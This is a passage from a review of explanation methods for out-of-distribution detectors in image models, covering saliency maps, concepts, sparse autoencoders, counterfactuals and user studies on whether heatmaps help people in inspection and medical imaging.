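With ResNet18, when the artefact had a dissimilar colour, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods based on hidden features and by 1.5 points for methods based on the classifier's output or its last features. The best choice of detector can therefore depend on the ink colour. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC about 7 points higher than the maximum softmax probability on red ink, but about 5 points lower on the other inks. The paper's headline figure is a 31.5% higher AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance on red ink than on black, although the paper doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

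The ink results also hold for the transformer, where the two feature distances lose 10 to 12 points. On the charts, the same distances lose less than one point.

The evidence on ink is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Only 22 photographs contained red ink and no other colour. Anthony and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 trained networks, which reduces the uncertainty due to training but not that due to having so few photographs. The chart comparison uses more than 900 images on each side, and its gaps are much smaller. The metal nuts add little evidence because there were only eight images of each ink colour, the two inks were almost equally far from the nut's colour, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about which ink counts as similar.

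They also chose the best layer for each type of artefact. A clinic couldn't do this without knowing which artefacts would appear. In some layers of ResNet18, the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than purple or black.

### Changing only the colour

Photographs with red ink might differ from the others in some other way, for example if they come from a clinic that uses thicker pens. To rule this out for the charts, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured them, shifting the average colour but keeping the texture. They turned the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion.

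With the Mahalanobis distance on ResNet18, AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.8% for charts recoloured black and rose from 95.4% to 96.1% for those recoloured to match the lesion. The charts and photographs were otherwise the same, so the colour made the difference. With the nearest-neighbour score, AUROC fell in both cases, by 5.4 points for the black charts and 1.7 points for the lesion-coloured ones, so recolouring itself seems to have had some effect.

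Anthony and colleagues trained two sets of networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The heart normally appears bright, but they darkened it in the second set's training images. They then tested both sets with the same kind of artefact, small squares of varying brightness placed at random positions in the images. With the ordinary networks, the Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares best, and its AUROC dropped by 6.3% on average from the brightest squares to the darkest. With the networks trained on dark hearts, it detected dark squares best, and AUROC dropped by 4.3% from the darkest to the brightest.

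A map of the score could highlight the square in all of these images without showing that the score depended on how bright the square was compared with a heart elsewhere in the image.

### Why a striking colour can add so little

The proposed explanation concerns the directions in which a network's features vary. Anthony and colleagues split the training features into perpendicular directions $v_k$ with variances $\lambda_k$. If $\mu$ is the mean of the features, a squared Mahalanobis distance is then

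$$S = \sum_k \frac{\big(v_k^{\top}(h-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A shift of 3 units adds 9 to the score in a direction with a variance of 1, but only 1 in a direction with a variance of 9. In an early layer of ResNet18, the directions that best separated similar from dissimilar ink tended to have high variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The score therefore gives less weight to differences in colour, and even a very unusual colour may add little to it.

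This explains the weak response to purple ink better than it explains the stronger response to red. An intervention also supports it. Anthony and colleagues removed the five feature directions most sensitive to the colour of the charts and tested the result on ink. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC rose from 63.6% to 75.8% on dissimilar ink but barely changed on red ink, from 77.0% to 77.5%. Removing directions can only lower a Mahalanobis distance, so the gain presumably comes from clean photographs losing more of their score than inked ones.

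The remedy requires examples of artefacts in several colours. Removing ten directions instead of five lowered the AUROC to 59.4% on dissimilar ink and 53.7% on red, and one of the other detectors got worse on both kinds of ink even with five. Varying the colours at random during training was no more reliable. On the transformer, it narrowed the gap for the nearest-neighbour score from about 12 points to 7, but lowered the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on red ink from 69.2% to 48.8%.

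### The photographs that nobody maps

A removal test can confirm that a rejection depended on the ink, but finding out whether the ink's colour mattered requires changing the colour and recomputing the score. Few people would think to do this after seeing a map that highlights the ink, because the map already looks right.

The failures are also hard to notice because the detector accepts photographs it should reject. At a threshold that accepts 80% of clean photographs, the nearest-neighbour score on ResNet18 accepted 24% of the photographs with red ink and 57% of those with other inks. If a clinic received 100 of each, its staff would see 76 rejections with red ink and 43 with other colours. If the maps for all these rejections highlighted the ink perfectly, they would suggest that the detector handles ink well. But the 57 accepted photographs with other inks would go straight to the classifier,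 even though purple and black ink make it less accurate.

Anthony and colleagues used seven attribution methods to check that a convolutional classifier focused on the lesions, and in their three example photographs all seven maps highlighted the lesion. This is reassuring about the diagnosis, but the maps don't indicate that purple ink would be harder to detect than red.

### Explaining a detector with concepts

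In this literature, a concept is a direction in a network's feature space that should correspond to something people recognise, such as stripes. A concept explanation replaces the unreadable columns of the table with fewer, readable ones. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) applied concept explanations to five detectors built on a convolutional network that recognises 50 kinds of animal.

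Their method measures how strongly the features at each position match each concept. A small additional network then tries to rebuild the layer's original features from these matches alone, and the rest of the classifier and the detector run on the rebuilt features. If the detector still separates familiar from unfamiliar images, the concepts contain the information that it needs. The measure of this is detection completeness,

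$$\eta = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{rebuilt}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}.$$

A detector whose AUROC falls from 90% to 86% on the rebuilt features has a completeness of (0.86 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5), or 0.9. A similar measure for the classifier compares its accuracy on the original and rebuilt features.

Choi and colleagues first learned concepts that only had to preserve the classifier's answers. They then added terms that made the rebuilt features and the detector's scores match the originals, and a term that favored concepts that differed between accepted and rejected images. This second step requires some OOD images for training. The results in the table use photographs of places as the OOD test images.

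| Detector | Classifier completeness, concepts for the classifier | Detection completeness, concepts for the classifier | Detection completeness, concepts for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.977 | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| Energy | 0.977 | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.990 | 0.715 | 0.961 |

The first set of concepts explains nearly everything about how the network tells animals apart, but it preserves only about two thirds of the energy detector's advantage over chance in recognizing unfamiliar inputs.

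To explain a single decision, Choi and colleagues rank the concepts by how much each one adds to completeness, using Shapley values. They also compare the image's concept scores with the average scores of correctly accepted images in the same predicted class. For images classified as collies, the most important concepts for the energy detector looked like "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The detector accepted one OOD photograph because its score for dog fur was as high as a real collie's. The photograph did contain fur, and Choi and colleagues consider this kind of mistake understandable.

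For dolphins, the two main concepts were "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". Choi and colleagues regard both as consistent with human intuition. Yet the sea is background, and a detector that relies on waves might classify a dolphin in a pool as out-of-distribution. A map that highlighted the water would raise the same question, but the concept also specifies the relevant property, which is the water's wavy surface.

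High completeness is good evidence that the concepts capture the information the detector uses, but it doesn't test their names, which describe example patches. The rebuilding network also receives the matches at every position, while the explanation shows users only the highest match for each concept. A set of concepts could therefore score well because their arrangement in the image was informative, and the bar chart would leave that out. Adding the term that makes accepted and rejected images look different made that contrast clearer for the energy detector, but it lowered completeness from 0.965 to 0.943, so the concepts described the detector slightly less well.

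### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A sparse autoencoder learns its concepts without information about classes or detectors. It rewrites a feature vector as a combination of many learned directions, called latents, and allows only a few to be active for any one image. This limit is meant to make each latent stand for a single thing.

SAID, the detector that Karmacharya and colleagues built on this idea, trains a separate autoencoder on each of several layers $l$. For each class it stores the average latent vector $\mu_{c,l}$ of the training images. It scores a new image by comparing the image's latent vectors $z_l$ with the averages for the predicted class $\hat{c}$:

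$$S_{\text{SAID}}(x) = -\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert \mu_{\hat{c},l}\rVert}.$$

On ViT-B/16, with ImageNet as the training set, SAID had an average AUROC of 92.4% over eight sets of unknown classes, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. Much of that lead comes from images that look nothing like ImageNet's, such as handwritten digits and items of clothing. On the two sets whose classes are closest to ImageNet's, SAID either tied the best competitor or beat it by 0.1 points.

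Karmacharya and colleagues labelled the latents by showing GPT-5.5 the training images that activated each one most strongly and asking what the images had in common. They then tested the labels on 200 ordinary images, 200 of unknown classes and 200 with a changed appearance. GPT-5.5 judged whether the most active concepts in each layer applied to each image. The concepts fitted the ordinary images more often than either kind of OOD image, and the difference was greater in the later layers.

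This result shows that the labels carry some meaning, although the test is lenient. The same model wrote and judged the labels, and it was told to reject a label only if it clearly didn't fit. The test also compares labels with images, not with the OOD score, so a label can describe an image well even if its latent had no effect on the decision. Karmacharya and colleagues themselves treat the pattern across layers as a diagnostic aid, since a mismatch in a late layer may have started in an earlier one.

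A more basic problem is that the most active latents are not always the ones that matter most. Suppose the detector compares the fox on the lawn with a dog breed, using three latents that stand for a bushy tail, fur and a collar. The fox's latent vector is (3, 4, 0) and the breed's average is (0, 4, 3), which gives a similarity of 16/25, or 0.64. Removing the bushy tail would raise the similarity to 0.80, and adding a collar with a strength of 3 would raise it to 0.86. The missing collar therefore has the larger effect, but a list of active concepts contains only the tail and the fur, so someone reading it would think the detector had responded mainly to the features of a fox.

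This is easy to correct with the formula by changing each latent in turn and recomputing the similarity. That would rank the latents faithfully, but the ranking would still depend on labels that come from familiar images. A latent labelled "spiders on a spider web" might respond to a cracked windscreen, and an OOD detector is likely to encounter such cases.

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 7,680 latents, 128 of them active at a time, on a transformer's class token. They found that each ImageNet class has characteristic latents, with little overlap between classes. OOD images mostly activate the characteristic latents of the class the network wrongly assigns them to, but more weakly and more evenly than real members of that class.

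Their score uses the predicted class's strongest latents, about 15% of the total. It scales the image's activations of these latents, and the class averages, so that each set sums to one. With $P_i$ and $Q_i$ for the resulting shares, the score is

$$S(x) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

On ViT-B/16, it accepted 41.0% of OOD images at the usual threshold, the lowest of the 13 methods compared (the next lowest was 43.4%). Its average AUROC was 87.3%, second to the highest average of 87.6%.

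Because of the scaling, this score depends only on the proportions of the activations, not on their overall strength. Suppose a class has average activations of 6, 3 and 1. An image with activations of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 scores zero because its shares are identical to the class's, even though its activations are half as strong. An image with activations of 4, 3.5 and 2.5 has the same total as the class but scores 0.12. A plot may accurately show weaker activation in a rejected image, but the weakness itself didn't cause the rejection, even though it is the most natural explanation. The score also ignores latents outside the chosen set, so a latent that responded only to foxes would probably have no effect. Oh and colleagues did not try to identify what the individual latents mean, so their patterns show that an image is unusual for its class, but not which property is unusual.

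### Adding a concept and watching the response

Three of the researchers behind NERO later took a more active approach. Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, present CAPS, a detector that adds a class's typical concepts to an image's representation and measures the response. A sparse autoencoder supplies the 20 latents that are most active for each class. CAPS adds up their directions to get a single concept vector $v_{\hat{c}}$ of length one for the predicted class. It then adds this vector, with strength $\beta$, to the class token $h$ in the transformer's final layer. The OOD score is the change in the predicted class's logit:

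$$S_{\text{CAPS}}(x) = f_{\hat{c}}(h+\beta v_{\hat{c}}) - f_{\hat{c}}(h).$$

The method works because the transformer rescales the class token to a standard size before computing the logits. Suppose the rescaled length is 1 and the concept vector is (1, 0). A token of (10, 0) already points in that direction, so adding the concept changes nothing after rescaling. A token of (0, 10) lacks the concept, so adding it raises the first number from 0 to about 0.10 after rescaling. Adding the concept should therefore have a larger effect on an unfamiliar image.

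CAPS had the best AUROC of 13 methods on retinal scans (93.7%, against 90.2% for the Mahalanobis distance) and on tissue images (95.3%, with the next best at 94.7%). On the endoscopy images of Kvasir-v2, it reached 79.6%, below the Mahalanobis distance's 84.1%. Chhetri and colleagues suspect that 800 training images per class were too few for the autoencoder to learn good concepts.

A clinician checked the concepts without knowing which images were OOD. The clinician saw groups of images that strongly activated the same latent, alongside OOD images that barely activated it but that the classifier had confidently put in the same class. The clinician consistently recognised shared features in the groups, such as the opening of the pylorus or traces of bile, and singled out the OOD images because they lacked these features. This is better evidence for the labels than a language model's agreement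 with itself, but it rests on one person's judgement of clear-cut cases, which the researchers selected for very high or very low activation.

The score can also rise because the token's values have a small spread, which is unrelated to the concepts. In the example above, the tokens (0, 5) and (0, 10) lack the concept equally, but the first number rises to about 0.20 for (0, 5), twice as far as for (0, 10). Chhetri and colleagues' formula for small changes includes this effect, since it divides the whole response by the spread. An image with a weak class token may therefore be rejected even if none of the expected concepts is missing. Adding random vectors, or the concepts of another class, would show how much of the response is specific to the predicted class, but the paper reports no such comparison. Because CAPS adds all 20 concepts at once, a high score also doesn't show which of them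 was missing.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to differ for the output to change. For a rejected photograph, it could be the same photograph with the smallest edit that would make the detector accept it. This image can show both where the edit is and what it changed, two kinds of information that maps and concepts provide separately.

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, build counterfactuals into the detector itself. In the simplest version, the method finds the nearest training image from each class other than the predicted one. If $h_y$ is the feature vector of that image for class $y$, $\mu$ is the mean of the training features and there are $C$ classes, the score is

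$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{y \neq \hat{c}}\frac{\lVert h(x)-h_y\rVert}{\lVert h(x)-\mu\rVert}.$$

The detector treats an image as unusual if it lies close to other classes relative to its distance from the mean. On ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the detector accepted 13.8% of OOD images at the usual threshold, compared with 50.5% for the best competing method. On CIFAR-10, it performed about as well as the other methods.

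The explanation consists of the training images that the detector retrieved. In one example, a small convolutional network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3. The user sees the most similar 3s, none of which looks much like the 8, and then the nearest images from the other classes. Some of the 2s are closer to the 8 than any of the 3s. Stoica and colleagues suggest that this helps a user recognise the input as something new.

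The retrieved images are real, so they cannot contain invented details. But a retrieved 2 differs from the 8 in many places, and nothing indicates which differences mattered. The images also show what would lead the network to choose another class, whereas a user asking about a rejection wants to know what would have made the detector accept the image. The score also depends on the distance from the training mean, which no retrieved neighbour shows. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the explanations consists of case studies, so the explanations' practical value is hard to assess.

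Generating an edited image would come closer to answering the user's question, but it would introduce new errors. An image generator may change several properties together, or make an edit that fools the detector without making the picture look normal to a person. Even the simple recolouring by Anthony and colleagues changed more than colour. Giving a black chart the colour of a lesion also reduces its contrast with pale skin, and the detector may have responded to that. The chest X-rays don't have this problem, because both sets of networks were given squares of the same brightness and differed only in their training.

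## Do maps help people understand and act on rejections?

Even a faithful map is useful only if it helps someone make a better decision. Factory workers may use it to find a scratch, and doctors to decide whether to overrule a detector. Engineers may use it to check whether the detector itself is faulty, or to decide which photographs to collect next. The evidence that maps help is much stronger for finding scratches than for the other tasks.

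### Finding a visible defect

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found the clearest benefit at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, they asked 48 workers to approve or reject 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Twenty-six of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of suspicious areas. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without a heatmap.

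| | Boards, score only | Boards, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on faulty items and the accuracy on sound ones. On the circuit boards, the system alone reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better. They took about five seconds per board, no longer than the others.

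The factory's heatmap had an advantage over most maps of rejections because it directly showed where a photograph differed from pictures of faultless boards. The system compared the images using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look, rather than a neural network. The map therefore didn't have to trace a score back through many layers, as a map for a vision transformer does. Normal boards of one type also look nearly identical, so a visible difference is likely to be a defect.

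The heatmap also showed workers where to look. A colleague's outline of the defect might have helped them just as much, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment shows that accurate information about a defect's location is useful, but not that the workers understood why the system gave its score.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which studies people's perceived understanding and trust, includes a written guide to a similar circuit-board heatmap. The guide includes a warning that the map shows where the model detected an anomaly, not why. But it also describes the bright regions both as areas that differ from a faultless board, which is a claim about location, and as areas that strongly influenced the assessment, which is a claim about what the assessment depended on.

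Directing attention can also do harm. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Highlights made participants faster, and also more accurate when they marked the fault. When a highlight marked an intact area instead of the fault, participants performed worse. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the fault less often. The removal map for coal images could cause the same problem when it concentrates on a metal object and leaves out a wooden one.

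### Overriding a rejection

To override a rejection, a person has to notice that the detector is wrong. The factory workers with heatmaps did this well, but the detector made only five mistakes on the 200 boards, and three of them were rejections of good boards. The result for overriding therefore depends on how people reacted to a few photographs.

Here the AI was a convolutional network and the maps came from Grad-CAM. The radiologists with heatmaps were more accurate than those without because they followed the AI more often when it was right. They overruled slightly fewer of its mistakes, but it again made only five, so the difference may be due to chance. Maps of X-rays may also be harder to check, because a radiologist has no healthy picture of the same chest, whereas a worker can compare a bright spot with the same place on a faultless board.

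*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) studied how people make a similar choice, whether to accept or reject a computer's alignment of a two-dimensional image with a three-dimensional one. Weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in practice, their accuracy was 54.7% without help, about 71% with the AI's verdict, and 68.1% with both the verdict and explanations. Participants still reported that they trusted the version with explanations more and found it more helpful.

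Reviews of medical studies show a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) collected 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, mostly heatmaps. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, but this count probably overstates what the explanations contribute. In one study that the review cites as a positive example, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. Most of the gain came from the predictions, and the improvement from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

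Only one of the review's stronger studies tested a real-time deployment. In it, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found an improvement, both with designs made specifically to counter overreliance. Two others found harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results.

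Many of these studies are also small or poorly controlled. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM. But they read every scan without the map first, so a second look at the same scan could explain some or all of the gain.

Some researchers suggest judging an output by where its map falls. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* found that four algorithms for diagnosing bowel polyps were more accurate when more of the heatmap lay on the polyp. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, radiologists were advised that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused outside the tumour.

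This rule can lead to the opposite of the right decision when applied to rejections. A map that highlights ink beside a mole is a reason to doubt a diagnosis, but the ink may be the right reason for a rejection. To develop a rule for overriding rejections, a clinic would have to check how often rejections are mistaken when the map highlights each kind of region.

### Which tasks suit a map?

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, most of them made with convolutional networks. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without maps, 55% reported a benefit, 30% harm and 70% no effect. The figures exceed 100% in total because one study can have several results.

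Maps rarely helped people classify images. In simple tasks, such as deciding whether a label fits an everyday object, people can already see the answer. In some difficult tasks, knowing where to look isn't enough. Someone estimating a person's exact age may know that wrinkles matter, but a map of the wrinkles doesn't show how to convert them into a number. But in older research on visual inspection, correct highlighting consistently helped people find targets. Müller excluded recent studies of visual inspection because they didn't separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the AI's answer, so the review doesn't contradict the Siemens result.

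Maps helped most consistently when people looked for biases in a model. Müller's explanation is that a map helps when the person needs to know which part of the image the model relies on. A model that recognises horses by a watermark relies on the wrong part, and a map can show this. A model that confuses two similar species of fox relies on the fox whether its answer is right or wrong. In studies of such confusions, maps did not help people predict the model's mistakes. Adding information about what the model had recognised in the highlighted region, for instance through concepts, worked better than maps alone in every study that tried it.

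A sensible-looking map can make errors harder to catch. Müller describes studies in which maps made people more likely to agree with the AI but no more accurate. In one of them, well-placed maps led people to agree with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong.

### Spotting a faulty detector

Maps are of limited help even for finding biases. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether maps reveal several kinds of fault, first by comparing models and then by asking people.

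One fault was reliance on backgrounds. The researchers pasted all the birds in a training set onto sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. A convolutional network trained on these images could sort empty backgrounds into the two classes with 97% accuracy. Most of the 15 attribution methods gave clear weight to the background. Their maps had a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 to an ideal background map, while random maps scored almost zero.

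Unfamiliar images were a harder case. Adebayo and colleagues made maps for small pictures of clothing using a model trained on such pictures and separate models trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The table compares the maps from the clothing model with those from the ImageNet model, a convolutional network. A structural similarity of 1 means that two maps are identical. The rank correlation measures whether they put the pixels in the same order of importance, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

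| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.57 | −0.002 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | −0.010 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | −0.002 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The gradient maps look alike, although the two models rank the pixels in unrelated orders. This is possible if both maps show the outline of a shirt but mark different parts of it as most important. Someone looking at the ImageNet model's map would see a shirt and couldn't tell that the model had been trained on very different pictures.

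The pictures contain little besides the clothing, which makes similar maps more likely, as Yona and Greenfeld pointed out for handwritten digits. The maps also explain the models' ordinary outputs rather than OOD scores, whose maps might look different. The result is therefore a reason for caution about judging maps by eye, but it doesn't directly test maps of rejections.

For the second part, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list played the role of quality testers at a company that sells image classifiers. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready for sale. With gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the model that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

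| Map shown | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With integrated gradients, participants rated the flawed model slightly higher than the sound one. For every method, most participants said the flawed model's map did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants more firmly rejected other faulty models, such as one trained on random labels and one with a randomised last layer, but mainly because those models predicted the wrong breeds.

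The same happened when participants saw the output of a model without defects for dog breeds it had not been trained on. Every label was wrong, and participants said they rejected the model because of the labels. The maps did little to help them notice that the breeds were unfamiliar to the model.

Adebayo and colleagues note that people may have relied on labels because dog breeds are easy to check, and that this might change in a task where they have no expertise. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps added. The 2022 study of unknown spurious signals included one, and maps lowered the flawed model's rating only modestly.

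An OOD detector may output only "unfamiliar", which gives a tester no wrong breed name to notice. People might then examine the map more carefully, or they might accept any map that highlights something odd. Neither part of the 2020 study tested this, so its results may be too optimistic or too pessimistic for rejections. A direct test would show people correct and mistaken rejections, each with the faithful map, a map from another photograph or no map, and count how often they identified the mistakes.

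### Choosing what data to collect

When a detector keeps rejecting good images, a map might help people identify which training examples are missing, but there is little evidence for this use. Müller's review includes no task in which people chose new data and researchers then measured whether the model improved. In interviews covered by the review, AI developers said maps helped them form hypotheses about what a model used and why it lacked robustness. But developers sometimes stopped searching after finding one apparent problem in a few images, and it was not always clear what they should do about it.

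Maps did poorly at finding wrong labels in training data. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the bird and dog photographs the wrong label and trained a network on them. They compared its maps of mislabelled photographs with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of which labels were wrong. A method that ranks training examples by their influence on the model did better in a small trial with 50 mislabelled photographs. With that method, a person would have had to check 11% of the training set, on average, to find a mislabelled photograph.

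Suppose a skin-lesion detector often rejects clean photographs, and the maps highlight dark hair. The clinic could add 100 clean photographs with dark hair to its reference set. To test whether the maps helped, it would also need to try instead adding 100 clean photographs chosen without them, such as those with the highest OOD scores, and compare the number of mistaken rejections on new photographs. With a distance-based score, this takes fairly little work because the clinic only has to update the stored features, not retrain the network.

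### Stories that no observation could refute

People often explain a model's behaviour in ways that go beyond what a map shows. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined such explanations for neural networks that learn to play video games. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Researchers took the bright regions to be the network's focus in all 46 claims, and went on to explain its behaviour in 40. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

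One paper claimed that an agent had noticed a diver, misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it's unclear what observation could prove this false. If the agent shoots at the next diver, one can say it misunderstood again, and if it doesn't, one can say it understood. The story fits either result because "misunderstood" has no meaning apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

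Atrey and colleagues recommend stating what a map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should follow, then changing the game to check the prediction. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A map highlighted a tunnel through the wall, which seemed to confirm a popular story that agents learn to aim the ball through such tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay highlighted wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other.

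For an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen. Atrey and colleagues changed this number in four ways, for example by holding it constant or replacing it with random values. The agent played worse, to different degrees, while the highlighting stayed much the same. The displayed score affected the agent, but the maps showed almost nothing about how. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses and that confirming one requires an experiment.

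The same approach works for a rejected photograph. Someone who sees a map highlighting the ink might say that the detector recognised something foreign on the skin, but this explanation would fit almost any rejection. A testable version is that the detector has learned to respond to foreign marks. If so, adding a pen mark to a clean photograph should raise the OOD score by a similar amount whatever the mark's colour or position, and a dark hair of the same size should raise it much less. The prediction fails if red ink raises the score far more than purple ink does, which Anthony and colleagues' results make likely for many detectors. A narrower claim about red marks might still hold, but it would need testing on photographs that weren't used to form it.
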